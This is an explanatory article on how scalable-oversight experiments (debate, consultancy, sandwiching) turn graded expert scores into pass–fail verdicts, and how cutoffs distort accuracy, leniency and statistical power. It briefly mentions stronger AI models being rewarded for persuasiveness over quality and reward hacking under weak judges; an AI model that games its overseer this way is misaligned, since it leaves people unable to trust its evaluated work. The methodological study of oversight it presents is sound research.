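# Turning graded quality scores into pass–fail verdicts in AI oversight experiments

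## Why experimenters turn grades into pass or fail

An oversight experiment tests whether a judge can tell good outputs from bad ones when they come from an AI system more capable than the judge. The judge, or overseer, may be a person without training in the subject or a smaller AI model. This matters because developers train AI models partly on someone's approval of their outputs, and approval becomes a poor guide to quality once the work is too hard for the approver to check. The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* compares the situation to paying an expert according to how good an answer looks to a non-expert. The expert then has a strong incentive to be persuasive, and the larger the task, the less an answer's persuasiveness reflects its quality.

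When the outputs are essays, reports or code reviews, experts have to grade them, usually on a scale. An experimenter who wants a simple score for the overseer can then choose a cutoff on the scale and count every output graded at or above it as acceptable. Statisticians call this dichotomization. It takes one line of analysis code, and it can affect which oversight method appears to work.

### How an oversight experiment works

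The experimenter collects outputs from the stronger model, asks the overseer to judge them, and compares those judgments with a reference more trustworthy than the overseer, such as an answer key or a panel of experts. The overseer then judges under a different oversight protocol, meaning a different procedure for reaching a judgment. For example, the overseer might judge alone first and then with help from an AI. If the judgments come closer to the reference under one protocol, that is evidence for that protocol.

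The reference is hard to obtain because the concern is with work that nobody can check. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using tasks on which the model does better than the unaided overseer but worse than specialists. The specialists supply the reference, and the overseer works without their help. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) set out an experimental design of this kind and tried it on two question-answering tests, MMLU and QuALITY.

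Debate has received the most attention of these protocols. Two AI models argue for opposing answers and the overseer decides which is right, in the hope that each model will expose flaws in the other's case that the overseer would have missed. In a critique protocol, only one model defends the output and a second comments on it. The overseer reads both and gives a verdict on the output. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with two simpler arrangements, one in which the judge answers alone and another, called consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions.

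### Outputs that can be partly right

Scoring the overseer is easy when there is an answer key. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed human judges pairs of statements about little-known technologies, one true and one false. The judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Under consultancy, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. These figures are easy to interpret because they are shares of correct choices, and random guessing would get 50%.

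A code review has no answer key. Suppose a review finds two of the three bugs in a program and reports a fourth that does not exist. The review is neither right nor wrong, and a reader who had to choose one would first have to decide how much a missed bug matters. Much of what people want from AI is like this. In a post that accompanies a paper of the same title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers write that nearly all tasks have some fuzzy elements, and they list writing quality and open-ended research among those that are fuzzy throughout.

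Experts can still say how good such an output is, and a graded scale records their judgment. The reference grade is the expert score that the experiment treats as the standard. The shortest scale in common use has three steps, 0, 0.5 and 1. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models understand data from industrial robots, uses this scale for free-form answers and takes the median of three AI judges as the score. It tests capability and has no overseer, but its grades show what partial credit looks like in practice. One set of 143 questions asked for the single setting that was wrong on a robot, for example a payload mass of 0 kg for a payload that weighs 1.5 kg. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 tended to reply with eight to twelve general tuning suggestions that included the payload, which could earn half credit at best. It got one full mark, 67 half marks and 75 zeros, a mean of 0.241.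 On another 143 questions, about diagnosing faults, its mean was similar at 0.189, but only 9.8% of the answers got half marks, while 14.0% got full marks and 76.2% got zero.

Converting scores to right or wrong would change little for the fault questions, because nearly every answer is already at one end of the scale. For the wrong-setting questions, someone has to decide whether the 67 half marks pass. The pass rate (the share of outputs at or above the cutoff) is nearly 48% if they do and below 1% if they don't.

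The steps on a longer scale need to be described in words. *Libra* (2025), a study of the models that score outputs during training, has its judges grade responses from 0 (completely incorrect) to 4 (completely correct). The middle grade is for responses that mix correct and incorrect information, which can vary widely. Scales of 1 to 5 and 0 to 10 work the same way.

A score from 0 to 100 is often a rescaled grade from a shorter scale, or a sum of scores on separate criteria. *RubricCraft* (2026) multiplies a judge's grade from 0 to 4 by 25. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) divides 100 points among the criteria that apply to an answer. On some dimensions of quality, it then multiplies each share by 1 for a criterion met, 0.5 for one partly met, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One answer with seven criteria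 met one, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored (100/7) × 2.5 = 35.71. An answer that met three criteria, omitted three and made an error on the last would get the same score. Some information is therefore lost in the grade before anyone converts it to a pass or fail.

### The reasons for collapsing a scale

The most obvious reason to turn grades into pass or fail is to report a familiar accuracy figure. Verdict accuracy is the share of outputs on which the overseer's pass–fail verdict matches the output's pass–fail label. Percentages made from grades are easy to misread. *RubricCraft* warns that its score of 85% means 85% of the maximum grade, not success on 85% of tasks. Some measurements also require a yes-or-no decision. *EduPanel* (2026) showed twelve experts an AI judge's scores for teaching videos, including some with planted errors of at least two points. To report how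 often the experts caught an error, an experimenter has to decide what counts as catching one.

Experimenters also turn grades into pass or fail to make results easier to compare. Earlier oversight experiments mostly reported accuracy on questions with two or a few possible answers, which is hard to compare with a correlation from a new experiment. Other AI evaluations also simplify grades for comparability. *RECITE* (2026), in which models revise eligibility criteria based on evidence documents, uses grades from 0 to 4 as its main measure but also reports a binary acceptability rate for continuity with earlier work. *CQA-Eval* (2025), which covers long answers to clinical questions, reduces five-point ratings to three points so that its different settings are comparable.

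Pass or fail can also be easier to explain to graders. An expert who must choose between a 6 and a 7 needs a description of both, while a binary rule may fit in a sentence. For part of its analysis, *CQA-Eval* treats a whole answer as incorrect if it contains a single incorrect sentence. But this simplicity only helps if graders are asked for a binary judgment from the start. If experts have already graded every output from 0 to 10, converting the grades to pass or fail doesn't save the effort of writing and learning the longer instructions.

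Some experimenters distrust fine distinctions. The best evidence for their view comes from *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, which compared AI judges with human annotators on three-level and two-level grading. It measured agreement with macro-F1, the average across categories of how well the judge's labels match the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores were 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without distinguishing outputs any better.

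Part of that gain, though, comes from having fewer labels, which makes chance agreement more likely. If all labels were equally common, a judge who labelled at random would agree about 0.33 of the time with three levels and 0.50 with two. If agreement were rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, it would still rise, but by less, from roughly a third to roughly a half.

*RECITE* suggests the opposite. When ten experts checked its AI judge in 200 paired ratings, agreement was 0.694 on the graded scale and 0.292 on the binary question, measured by kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This comparison is not like for like either, because the graded version of kappa gives credit for near misses, which are impossible on a binary question. The binary figure is also very uncertain (± 0.286). Graders' ability to make fine distinctions seems to vary with the task, so experimenters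 should check it before assuming it or ruling it out. The length of the scale may matter too. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found that people and AI judges agreed most on 0–5 and least on 0–10.

### What recent oversight studies do

Most oversight researchers never have to decide whether to turn grades into pass or fail, because they pick tasks that have an answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as judge. They chose mathematics because an automatic checker could compare each final answer with the right one, and they scored the judge on whether it predicted the checker's result. No such checker exists for summaries of long documents, open-ended research or trade-offs between subjective values, which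 is where the researchers say protocols such as debate are most needed.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made the same choice for the same reason. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 abstract puzzles and found that debate helped in three of five pairings of models. They hypothesize that the mechanism carries over to fuzzier work. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, sought a wide range of tasks and assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, yet every item is a multiple-choice question or a free-text question that they could mark right or wrong. Even the items on detecting deception are multiple choice. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove bounds on how often a human reviewer accepts a false claim, and they exclude from their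 model any statement without a definite truth value.

Graded numbers appear in these experiments, but they usually measure something other than quality. The judge in the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues votes eight times on each solution, and six votes in favour give a reward of 0.75. The reward reflects how consistently the judge favours the solution, which is itself either correct or incorrect. Carro and colleagues asked their judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and participants in *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment with two-answer questions, used a slider to show how probable they thought each answer was. In all three studies the reference is binary, so there is no quality scale to divide into pass and fail.

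*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, comes closest to using a cutoff. Raters sorted sentences from AI responses into five categories: accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed, and not in need of attribution. To calculate accuracy, the researchers merged the last four into "inaccurate". They counted an answer as wrong if the rater said they could not decide. By this measure, people working alone were right 75.1% of the time, the AI rater 87.7%, and a combination of the AI with people who saw the evidence it had found 91.3%. All these figures depend on the merger, which treats a sentence that needs no source the same as a false one. The researchers merged categories only in the raters' answers, since the reference labels were binary from the start. They checked single sentences instead of whole responses because good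 reference labels were easier to collect that way.

Few oversight experiments grade free-form outputs on a scale, use a cutoff to turn the grades into pass or fail, and report how they did so. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that it is unclear whether debate and related methods work at all for fuzzy research tasks that are hard to supervise. The gap matters because experiments that could settle this question will need graded references. Most of what is known about the effects of a cutoff comes from other kinds of AI evaluation, from statistics and from educational testing.

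### A running example

In a hypothetical experiment, experts grade 200 free-form outputs from 0 to 10. These reference grades roughly follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of the outputs get between 4 and 8. The fit can only be rough because an exact bell curve would place four or five outputs above 10. The example uses a 0–10 scale to make the calculations easy, regardless of how well people and AI judges agree when they use it.

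An overseer scores the same outputs from 0 to 10 under two protocols. The correlation between the overseer's scores and the reference grades is 0.6 when the overseer works without help and 0.7 when an AI assistant helps. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores and grades rise and fall together along an exact straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

Someone who knows only the average would guess 6 for every output, with a typical error of 2 points. Making the best linear use of the overseer's score reduces the typical error to 2 × √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation. This is 1.6 points for the unaided overseer and about 1.4 for the assisted one.

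On the graded scale, the assistant helps somewhat. Leniency, the tendency to be generous with all outputs alike, affects verdict accuracy but not correlation. An overseer who added a point to every score would have the same correlation as before. To report an accuracy for this experiment, someone has to choose a cutoff on the experts' scale and another on the overseer's.

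## From a grade to a verdict, and from verdicts to accuracy

An experimenter who has expert grades and overseer scores for the same outputs can apply a cutoff to either set or to both. Measuring verdict accuracy requires a cutoff on both. Applying a cutoff to only one set gives other measures, which keep more of the original information.

### Which scores to cut

Suppose the experimenter in the running example cuts only the overseer's scores, at 6. Every output then has a verdict and a full reference grade, so the experimenter can compare the average reference grades of passed and failed outputs. These averages would be about 7.0 and 5.0 for the unaided overseer, and 7.1 and 4.9 with the assistant. If the experimenter cuts only the reference grades, each output has a pass–fail label and an overseer score. The natural measure is then how often an acceptable output gets a higher score than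 an unacceptable one. An overseer who adds a point to every score does no worse on this measure.

With a cutoff on both scales, each output has a label and a verdict, which either match or don't. The two cutoffs can be different numbers, because an overseer's 6 may not mean the same thing as an expert's 6. Experimenters might still use the same number, or they might set the overseer's cutoff so that the overseer passes as many outputs as the experts do. They can also ask the overseer for a pass or fail directly, as most debate experiments do. The overseer still applies a standard then, but the experimenters can't see it or adjust it afterwards.

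The calculations below assume that the overseer's scores have the same mean and spread as the reference grades, so the same share of outputs passes a given cutoff on both scales. They also treat grades as continuous. If everyone graded in whole points, an output worth 7.6 would get an 8, and about 23% of outputs, rather than 16%, would reach a cutoff of 8.

### Averaging the graders or letting them vote

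When several experts grade each output, the experimenter can average their grades and then apply the cutoff, or apply the cutoff to each grade and take a majority vote. The two methods can give different verdicts. Suppose an output needs a 6 or higher to pass, and three experts give it 3, 6 and 7. It fails on the mean, which is 5.33, but passes the vote two to one. With grades of 5, 5 and 9, it passes on the mean, which is 6.33, but fails the vote two to one.

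A vote ignores how far each grade is from the cutoff, while a single extreme grade can move a mean of three a long way. Which is better depends on why the experts disagree. If the 3 was a slip, the vote keeps it from changing the label, but if the expert who gave it had found a serious flaw that the others missed, the vote discards the most useful grade. With an odd number of graders, applying the cutoff to the median always gives the same label as the vote, because the middle grade reaches the cutoff exactly when most of the grades do. FactoryBench, the industrial-robot benchmark, already uses the median, so the order of combining grades and applying the cutoff would make no difference there.

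Adding graders helps less if they make the same mistakes. A majority vote of three judges who are each right 80% of the time would be right 89.6% of the time if their errors were independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a study of AI judges, found that its juries did not reliably improve on single judges because their votes were not independent. In its statistical model, a correlation of 0.5 between the judges' errors would reduce the 89.6% to 81.6%, barely better than one judge. Averaging the scores before applying the cutoff doesn't solve this problem, because an error that all the graders share remains in the mean.

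### The four possible outcomes

Each output's label and verdict together give one of four possible outcomes. The counts below are for the unaided overseer's verdicts on 200 outputs in the running example, with a cutoff of 6 on both scales.

| | Reference grade 6 or above | Reference grade below 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer passes it** | Correct pass: about 70 | False pass: about 30 |
| **Overseer fails it** | False fail: about 30 | Correct fail: about 70 |

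About 140 of the 200 verdicts match their labels, so verdict accuracy is about 70%. This measure weights false passes and false fails equally, although one is often worse than the other. If developers use the verdicts to train a model, for example, a false pass rewards bad work, while a false fail only withholds a reward from good work.

Researchers report false passes as a share of all outputs or as a share of the unacceptable ones, sometimes under the same name. In this table, the 30 false passes are 15% of all outputs but 30% of the unacceptable ones. The first figure falls when there are fewer unacceptable outputs, even if the overseer is no better at spotting them.

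### Accuracy when half the outputs pass

For bell-shaped scores cut at the median, verdict accuracy depends only on the correlation, *r*, between the overseer's scores and the reference grades:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The formula has a short geometric proof. Rescaling both sets of scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 puts the cutoff at 0 on each. The reference grade X and the overseer score Y then satisfy Y = *r*X + √(1 − *r*²)E, where E is random noise that is independent of X and follows the same bell curve. If each output is plotted as a point with coordinates X and E, the cloud of points is circular, so a point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre.

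The line X = 0 separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, and the line Y = 0 separates the overseer's passes from its fails. Both lines go through the centre, and the angle between them is arccos(*r*). The verdict is wrong for points in the two wedges between the lines. Each wedge spans an angle of arccos(*r*) out of 2π, so the share of wrong verdicts is arccos(*r*)/π. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula above.

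For a correlation of 0.6, the angle is 53.1 degrees. The two wedges cover 106.3 of the 360 degrees, or 29.5%, so the unaided overseer is right 70.5% of the time. With the assistant, the correlation is 0.7 and accuracy is 74.7%. An overseer with no ability is right 50% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.9, which would be excellent agreement for free-form work, gives an accuracy of only 85.6%, because many outputs are close to the median, where a small disagreement can change the verdict.

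### Accuracy when few outputs pass

Suppose the experimenter counts only outputs graded 8 or above as good enough. About 16% of outputs reach that grade. The arcsine formula no longer applies, but numerical integration gives the accuracies for the new cutoff.

| | Cutoff of 6 | Cutoff of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided overseer | 70.5% | 82.8% |
| Overseer with the assistant | 74.7% | 85.1% |
| Rejecting every output | 50.0% | 84.1% |

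Both overseers appear much better than before, although neither has changed any scores. At the higher cutoff, someone who rejected all 200 outputs without reading them would be more accurate than the unaided overseer.

This happens because accuracy is a weighted average. If *p* is the share of outputs that are acceptable, then accuracy is *p* times the share of acceptable outputs that the overseer passes, plus (1 − *p*) times the share of unacceptable outputs that it fails. At a cutoff of 8, the unaided overseer passes only 46% of the acceptable outputs and fails 90% of the unacceptable ones, which make up 84% of the total. Its verdicts are still informative, since about 46% of the outputs it passes are acceptable, against 16% of all outputs. But they are not informative enough to beat failing every output, which is right 84% of the time.

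An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the pass rate. *VeRA* (2026) compared a single AI judge with a debate among AI agents on 195 candidate answers to mathematical problems. Over three runs, the single judge averaged 24.7 false passes and 27.7 false fails, an accuracy of 73%. The reported recall implies that only 58 of the 195 answers were correct, so rejecting every answer would have scored 70%. Debate averaged 3.0 false passes and 21.0 false fails, an accuracy of 88%. The improvement is clearly real, since both kinds of error fell. It is less clear how much of it is due to debate, because the debates used up to 25 model calls for each answer and the single judge used one.

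One remedy is to give the acceptable and unacceptable outputs equal total weight. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends this for AI judges, along with the related statistic Youden's J. J is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge passes minus the share of unacceptable outputs that it passes. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. A judge that rejects everything has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever share of the outputs is acceptable.

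When outputs are simply right or wrong, J does not depend on how many of each the experimenter includes. On a graded scale, however, raising the cutoff from 6 to 8 changes both the pass rate and which outputs count as acceptable, and J falls from 0.41 to 0.36 for the same unaided overseer. Balanced accuracy keeps a judge who rejects everything from scoring well, but it still depends on the cutoff.

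### Leniency and discrimination

If the unaided overseer added a point to every score and both cutoffs stayed at 6, its accuracy would fall from 70.5% to 67.7%, though its correlation with the experts would not change. False passes would rise from 15% to 26% of all outputs, and false fails would drop from 15% to 7%.

A protocol can have this effect by accident. An overseer who reads a fluent explanation from an AI assistant may judge outputs better but also score them more generously. If the assistant in the running example raised the correlation to 0.7 but also raised every score by 1.5 points, accuracy would be 67.3%, lower than without help. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the assistant made the overseer a worse judge.

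A stricter pass mark can raise an overseer's accuracy without improving its ability to tell outputs apart. At the reference cutoff of 8, the unaided overseer is 82.8% accurate. Its scores are only a rough guide to the grades, so the best linear prediction of an output's grade is 6 + 0.6 × (score − 6). An output is more likely than not to be acceptable only if this prediction is at least 8, which requires a score of about 9.3. If the overseer passed only outputs that met this stricter mark, its accuracy would rise to 85.2%, slightly above the assisted overseer's 85.1%, but it would reject 81% of the acceptable outputs.

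Signal detection theory separates an overseer's discrimination from its criterion. Discrimination, written *d*′, is the distance between the overseer's typical impression of a good output and of a bad one, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the cutoff the overseer uses to accept or reject an output. To calculate *d*′, a researcher converts the shares of bad and good outputs that the overseer rejected to positions on a standard bell curve, then subtracts the position for good outputs from the position for bad ones.

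Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this to five AI overseers that checked restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a user's criteria or violated exactly one. When there was a violation, a customer review on screen always revealed it. They varied how much the AI assistant claimed to have checked, from no account of its work to a detailed walkthrough and a statement that it had verified its answer.

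Overseers caught at least 99% of errors with every version, despite the fear that a confident account would make them miss some. But when the evidence did not show which restaurant each review described, the share of good recommendations they wrongly rejected rose from 39% to 60%, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The rejection rate for qwen3-next-80b rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models changed much less. Chen and colleagues calculate that *d*′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68, so they attribute the whole fall in accuracy to the criterion.

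That conclusion depends partly on the statistic. J fell from about 0.60 to 0.40 in the same data, because the overseers rejected many more good recommendations and had almost no room to catch more bad ones. When an overseer catches nearly every bad recommendation, a change of a fraction of a percentage point in the catch rate can shift *d*′ considerably, and a rate of 100% would make it infinite without a correction. Either way, almost all the additional errors were false fails. The researchers calculated that the detailed account would be worth having only if a false pass were about fifteen times as bad as a false fail.

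*OSReward* (2026), which tests how well AI judges can tell whether an AI agent has completed a computer task, reports that most judges are lenient. Accepting an incomplete task as a success made up two thirds of all errors and was the most common error for every judge. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and rates of agreement with an AI cannot show whether a form of assistance has changed how much evidence people require before accepting something.

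Overseers should not always be neutral. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who decide whether to accept an AI's advice, and finds that neutrality is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. When the AI is usually right, a person who leans towards accepting its advice does better. The stricter standard at a cutoff of 8 has the same effect. When most outputs belong to one category, an overseer gains accuracy by favouring that category, and an experimenter can mistake this gain for better judgment.

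### Discrimination in a debate experiment

Elasky and colleagues faced this problem when they tested debate on programming problems and abstract puzzles. Hidden tests and target grids supplied the labels, so the researchers did not have to choose a cutoff on a reference scale. The experiment therefore isolates what happens after the labels exist.

A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of the same model, the critic, read the solution and said whether it agreed. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The experiment mainly compared this setup with a form of consultancy that had the same proposer but no critic. The critic was free to agree, and the proposer always defended its own answer, so neither had to argue for something it thought was false.

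The researchers did not want to use accuracy as their main measure because judges could score well by approving almost everything. The proposers' solutions were right more often than wrong, and consultancy made judges more inclined to approve them. In a discussion under *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers point out that a judge who approved every solution by Claude Opus 4.6 would be 60.8% accurate.

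They used macro-F1 instead. F1 for passes is twice the number of correct passes, divided by that doubled number plus the false passes and false fails. F1 for fails uses correct fails in place of correct passes, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The judge that approves everything has an F1 of 0.756 for passes and 0 for fails, so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

The table shows the change from consultancy to debate. False passes and false fails are percentages of all verdicts.

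| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 |

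In the three pairings where debate helped, false passes fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and false fails hardly changed. Those points are a share of all solutions, so the fall is larger as a share of the wrong ones. About 26% of the solutions in the first pairing were wrong, and the judge went from passing roughly 60% of them to passing about a third. The gains in the other two pairings were too small to distinguish from zero.

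Macro-F1 is also affected by leniency, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post. It tends to be higher for judges who pass and fail solutions about equally often. If half the solutions are right, a judge who passes half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one who passes 90% at random has about 0.40. Debate could therefore raise macro-F1 just by making judges less lenient.

The researchers accepted the reader's point and checked it, but the change in leniency doesn't explain the result. On code, the larger Qwen judge passed 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random verdicts at those rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, so the change in leniency accounts for about 1 point of the 14-point gain. Accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points in this pairing and by about 11 in the Gemini and Opus pairings. The researchers also report that Youden's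 J improved significantly wherever macro-F1 had.

Some of the study's other comparisons do show an effect of leniency. Reading the rebuttals as well as the critic's opening statement made the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, more lenient but no more discerning. It changed 104 verdicts from fail to pass and only 28 from pass to fail. False passes rose from 11.1% to 14.9%, and false fails fell from 11.4% to 7.5%. The error rate barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.4%, and the published counts imply a *d*′ of about 1.4 both times.

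Accuracy can also improve while macro-F1 doesn't. Opus 4.5 misjudged 37.0% of puzzle solutions when it saw no explanation, and 30.3% after it read the proposer's defence of the solution. False fails fell from 21.0% to 2.5%, but false passes rose from 16.0% to 27.7%, and macro-F1 went from 0.621 to 0.615. Because most of the solutions were right, approving more of them removed more errors than it added. If most had been wrong, the same change in behaviour could easily have lowered accuracy.

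Elasky and colleagues think that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge must check the critic's claims for itself. In the three successful pairings, the judges did some checking of their own in 88% to 100% of their correct verdicts after consultancy or a full debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. These rates come from an AI reviewer whose work no human has verified, and with only five pairings, the explanation is a plausible hypothesis at best.

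The size of the gain is also less certain than its direction. The 14-point improvement for the larger Qwen pairing shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, to 3.3 with a stronger judge, and to 1.9, which could be chance, with both changes. In each case, the score after debate stayed about the same and the score after consultancy rose, so part of the original gain came from how badly the judge did without a critic.

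A later update to the post adds three pairings on mathematics. Debate beat consultancy in two of them, but the gpt-oss judge did just as well when it saw only the solution (macro-F1 of 0.750) as it did after debate (0.746). Its score after consultancy was 0.682, so for that judge, debate mostly avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence.

The same group had found the opposite in earlier work. In one coding experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, in which two models each proposed a solution, the judge passed 90% of the wrong solutions after a debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw no arguments. At the time, they blamed judges who believed anything that sounded plausible. The later paper mainly attributes the result to the benchmark, where ambiguous instructions and faulty tests had marked some reasonable solutions as wrong. If so, some of those false passes were correct verdicts on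 mislabeled solutions.

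## How much information the cutoff discards

With a cutoff of 6, outputs graded 7.1 and 9.8 both pass, and the difference between them is lost. An output graded 5.9 fails, although it is much closer to the 7.1 than the 9.8 is. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, describe the same problem in medicine, where researchers often sort patients into two groups by a measurement such as body mass index. This treats patients just either side of the cutoff as very different when they are very similar.

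Pass–fail verdicts discard the differences among passing outputs and among failing ones, so an experimenter who uses them needs more outputs to detect the same effect. Statisticians have worked out how many more, mostly for medicine and psychology. Their results also apply to oversight experiments because they depend only on the shape of the score distribution and the position of the cutoff.

### Cutting one set of scores

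Suppose a developer trains one model under each of two oversight protocols, and experts grade *n* outputs from each model. Each model's grades follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the two means differ by a small amount δ. The difference between the average grades has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*), so the true difference is (δ/σ)√(*n*/2) standard errors. The experimenter is more likely to detect the difference when this number is larger.

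Suppose the experimenter sets the cutoff *z* standard deviations from the mean, where a share *p* of outputs pass. Shifting the bell curve up by δ moves a thin slice of outputs over the cutoff. The slice is δ/σ standard deviations wide and about φ(*z*) high, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve, so the pass rate rises by about φ(*z*)δ/σ. The difference between two pass rates has a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing the rise by this standard error gives the effect in standard errors, which is the earlier figure multiplied by φ(*z*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

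Because the number of standard errors grows with the square root of *n*, squaring this multiplier converts it into a share of the sample:

efficiency = φ(*z*)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

An efficiency of 0.64 means that 100 pass–fail labels provide as much information as 64 full grades. The table applies the formula to the running example, where grades have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The last column shows the number of outputs the experimenter needs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in mean grade, at the usual 5% significance level.

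| Analysis | Pass rate | Efficiency | Outputs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grades | – | 1 | about 250 |
| Cutoff of 6 | 50% | 0.64 | about 395 |
| Cutoff of 7 | 31% | 0.58 | about 430 |
| Cutoff of 8 | 16% | 0.44 | about 570 |
| Cutoff of 9 | 7% | 0.27 | about 930 |
| Cutoff of 10 | 2% | 0.13 | about 1,900 |

A cutoff at the mean discards the least, but the experimenter still loses 36% of the information. Kyomuhangi, Abeku and colleagues (2020) credit this figure to Fedorov and colleagues (2009) in *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference*. Altman and Royston round it to a third of the data.

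The psychologist Jacob Cohen had reached nearly the same number a quarter of a century earlier, in *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983). He considered a researcher who measures two things on the same people and tests whether they are correlated. If the true correlation is 0.30, a sample of 80 gives a 78% chance of detecting it. Splitting one of the variables at its mean lowers the correlation to 0.239 and the chance of detection to 57%, the same chance that 50 people would give with the original scores. The split is therefore equivalent to losing 38% of the sample. This is slightly more than 36% because Cohen worked with correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 and the formula above describes very small effects. For an 80% chance of detection, the researcher would need 133 people with the split variable, instead of 84 with the original scores.

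Cohen also found that the efficiency falls to half when the cutoff is 0.81 standard deviations from the mean, or a grade of about 7.6 in the running example. He complained that psychiatric researchers often cut near the end of a scale to count a symptom only when they were sure a patient had it. An oversight experimenter who counts only excellent outputs as acceptable likewise loses information in order to be more certain that the accepted outputs are good.

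Researchers don't seem to use large enough samples to fully make up for the lost information. Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, summarises a study of 21,435 clinical trials he did with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. About two thirds of the trials had a yes-or-no outcome. These trials were larger on average than those with a numerical outcome, yet their standard errors were also larger and fewer of their results were statistically significant. Some of the yes-or-no outcomes, such as death, must have been binary by nature, so the loss was unavoidable. In many others, the researchers had cut a numerical measurement to divide patients into responders and non-responders, a habit that Senn (2003), in *Disappointing dichotomies*, called regrettably common.

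Reducing grades to two categories discards much more information than reducing them to a few. Altman and Royston write that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups, and the same kind of calculation supports this. If the categories are equally common, three keep 79% of the information in bell-shaped grades, four keep 86% and five keep 90%. Rounding the running example's grades to whole points loses only about 2%. Experts who grade on a short scale such as 0 to 4 therefore lose little information, and most of the loss occurs when the experimenter reduces their five categories to two.

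Experimenters sometimes cut a variable that they only want to adjust for. For example, they might sort tasks into easy and hard to compare two protocols on tasks of similar difficulty. The tasks within each group still differ in difficulty, and if one protocol happened to get the easier tasks in both groups, the experimenter would mistake that advantage for an effect of the protocol. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, call this residual confounding and advise against cutting explanatory variables at all. In their analysis of data from a trial in primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, a carefully built model that used patients' exact bilirubin levels explained 31% more of the variability than one that used only whether each level was above the median.

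### Cutting both sets of scores

Measuring verdict accuracy requires two cutoffs, and each one discards information. Cohen calculated that splitting both variables at their means is equivalent to discarding about 60% of the sample. In his example of 80 people and a true correlation of 0.30, the effective sample size would fall to 32, and the chance of detecting the correlation would fall from 78% to 39%.

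Cohen's approximation, in which the double cut multiplies any correlation by 0.637, is accurate only for weak correlations. The exact value, which follows from the arcsine formula for verdict accuracy, is (2/π)arcsin(*r*). This turns a correlation of 0.7 into 0.49, where Cohen's multiplier gives 0.45, so the cut shrinks strong correlations proportionally less than he thought. It still discards more information when the correlation is strong, because the loss also depends on how precisely the experimenter can estimate the reduced correlation.

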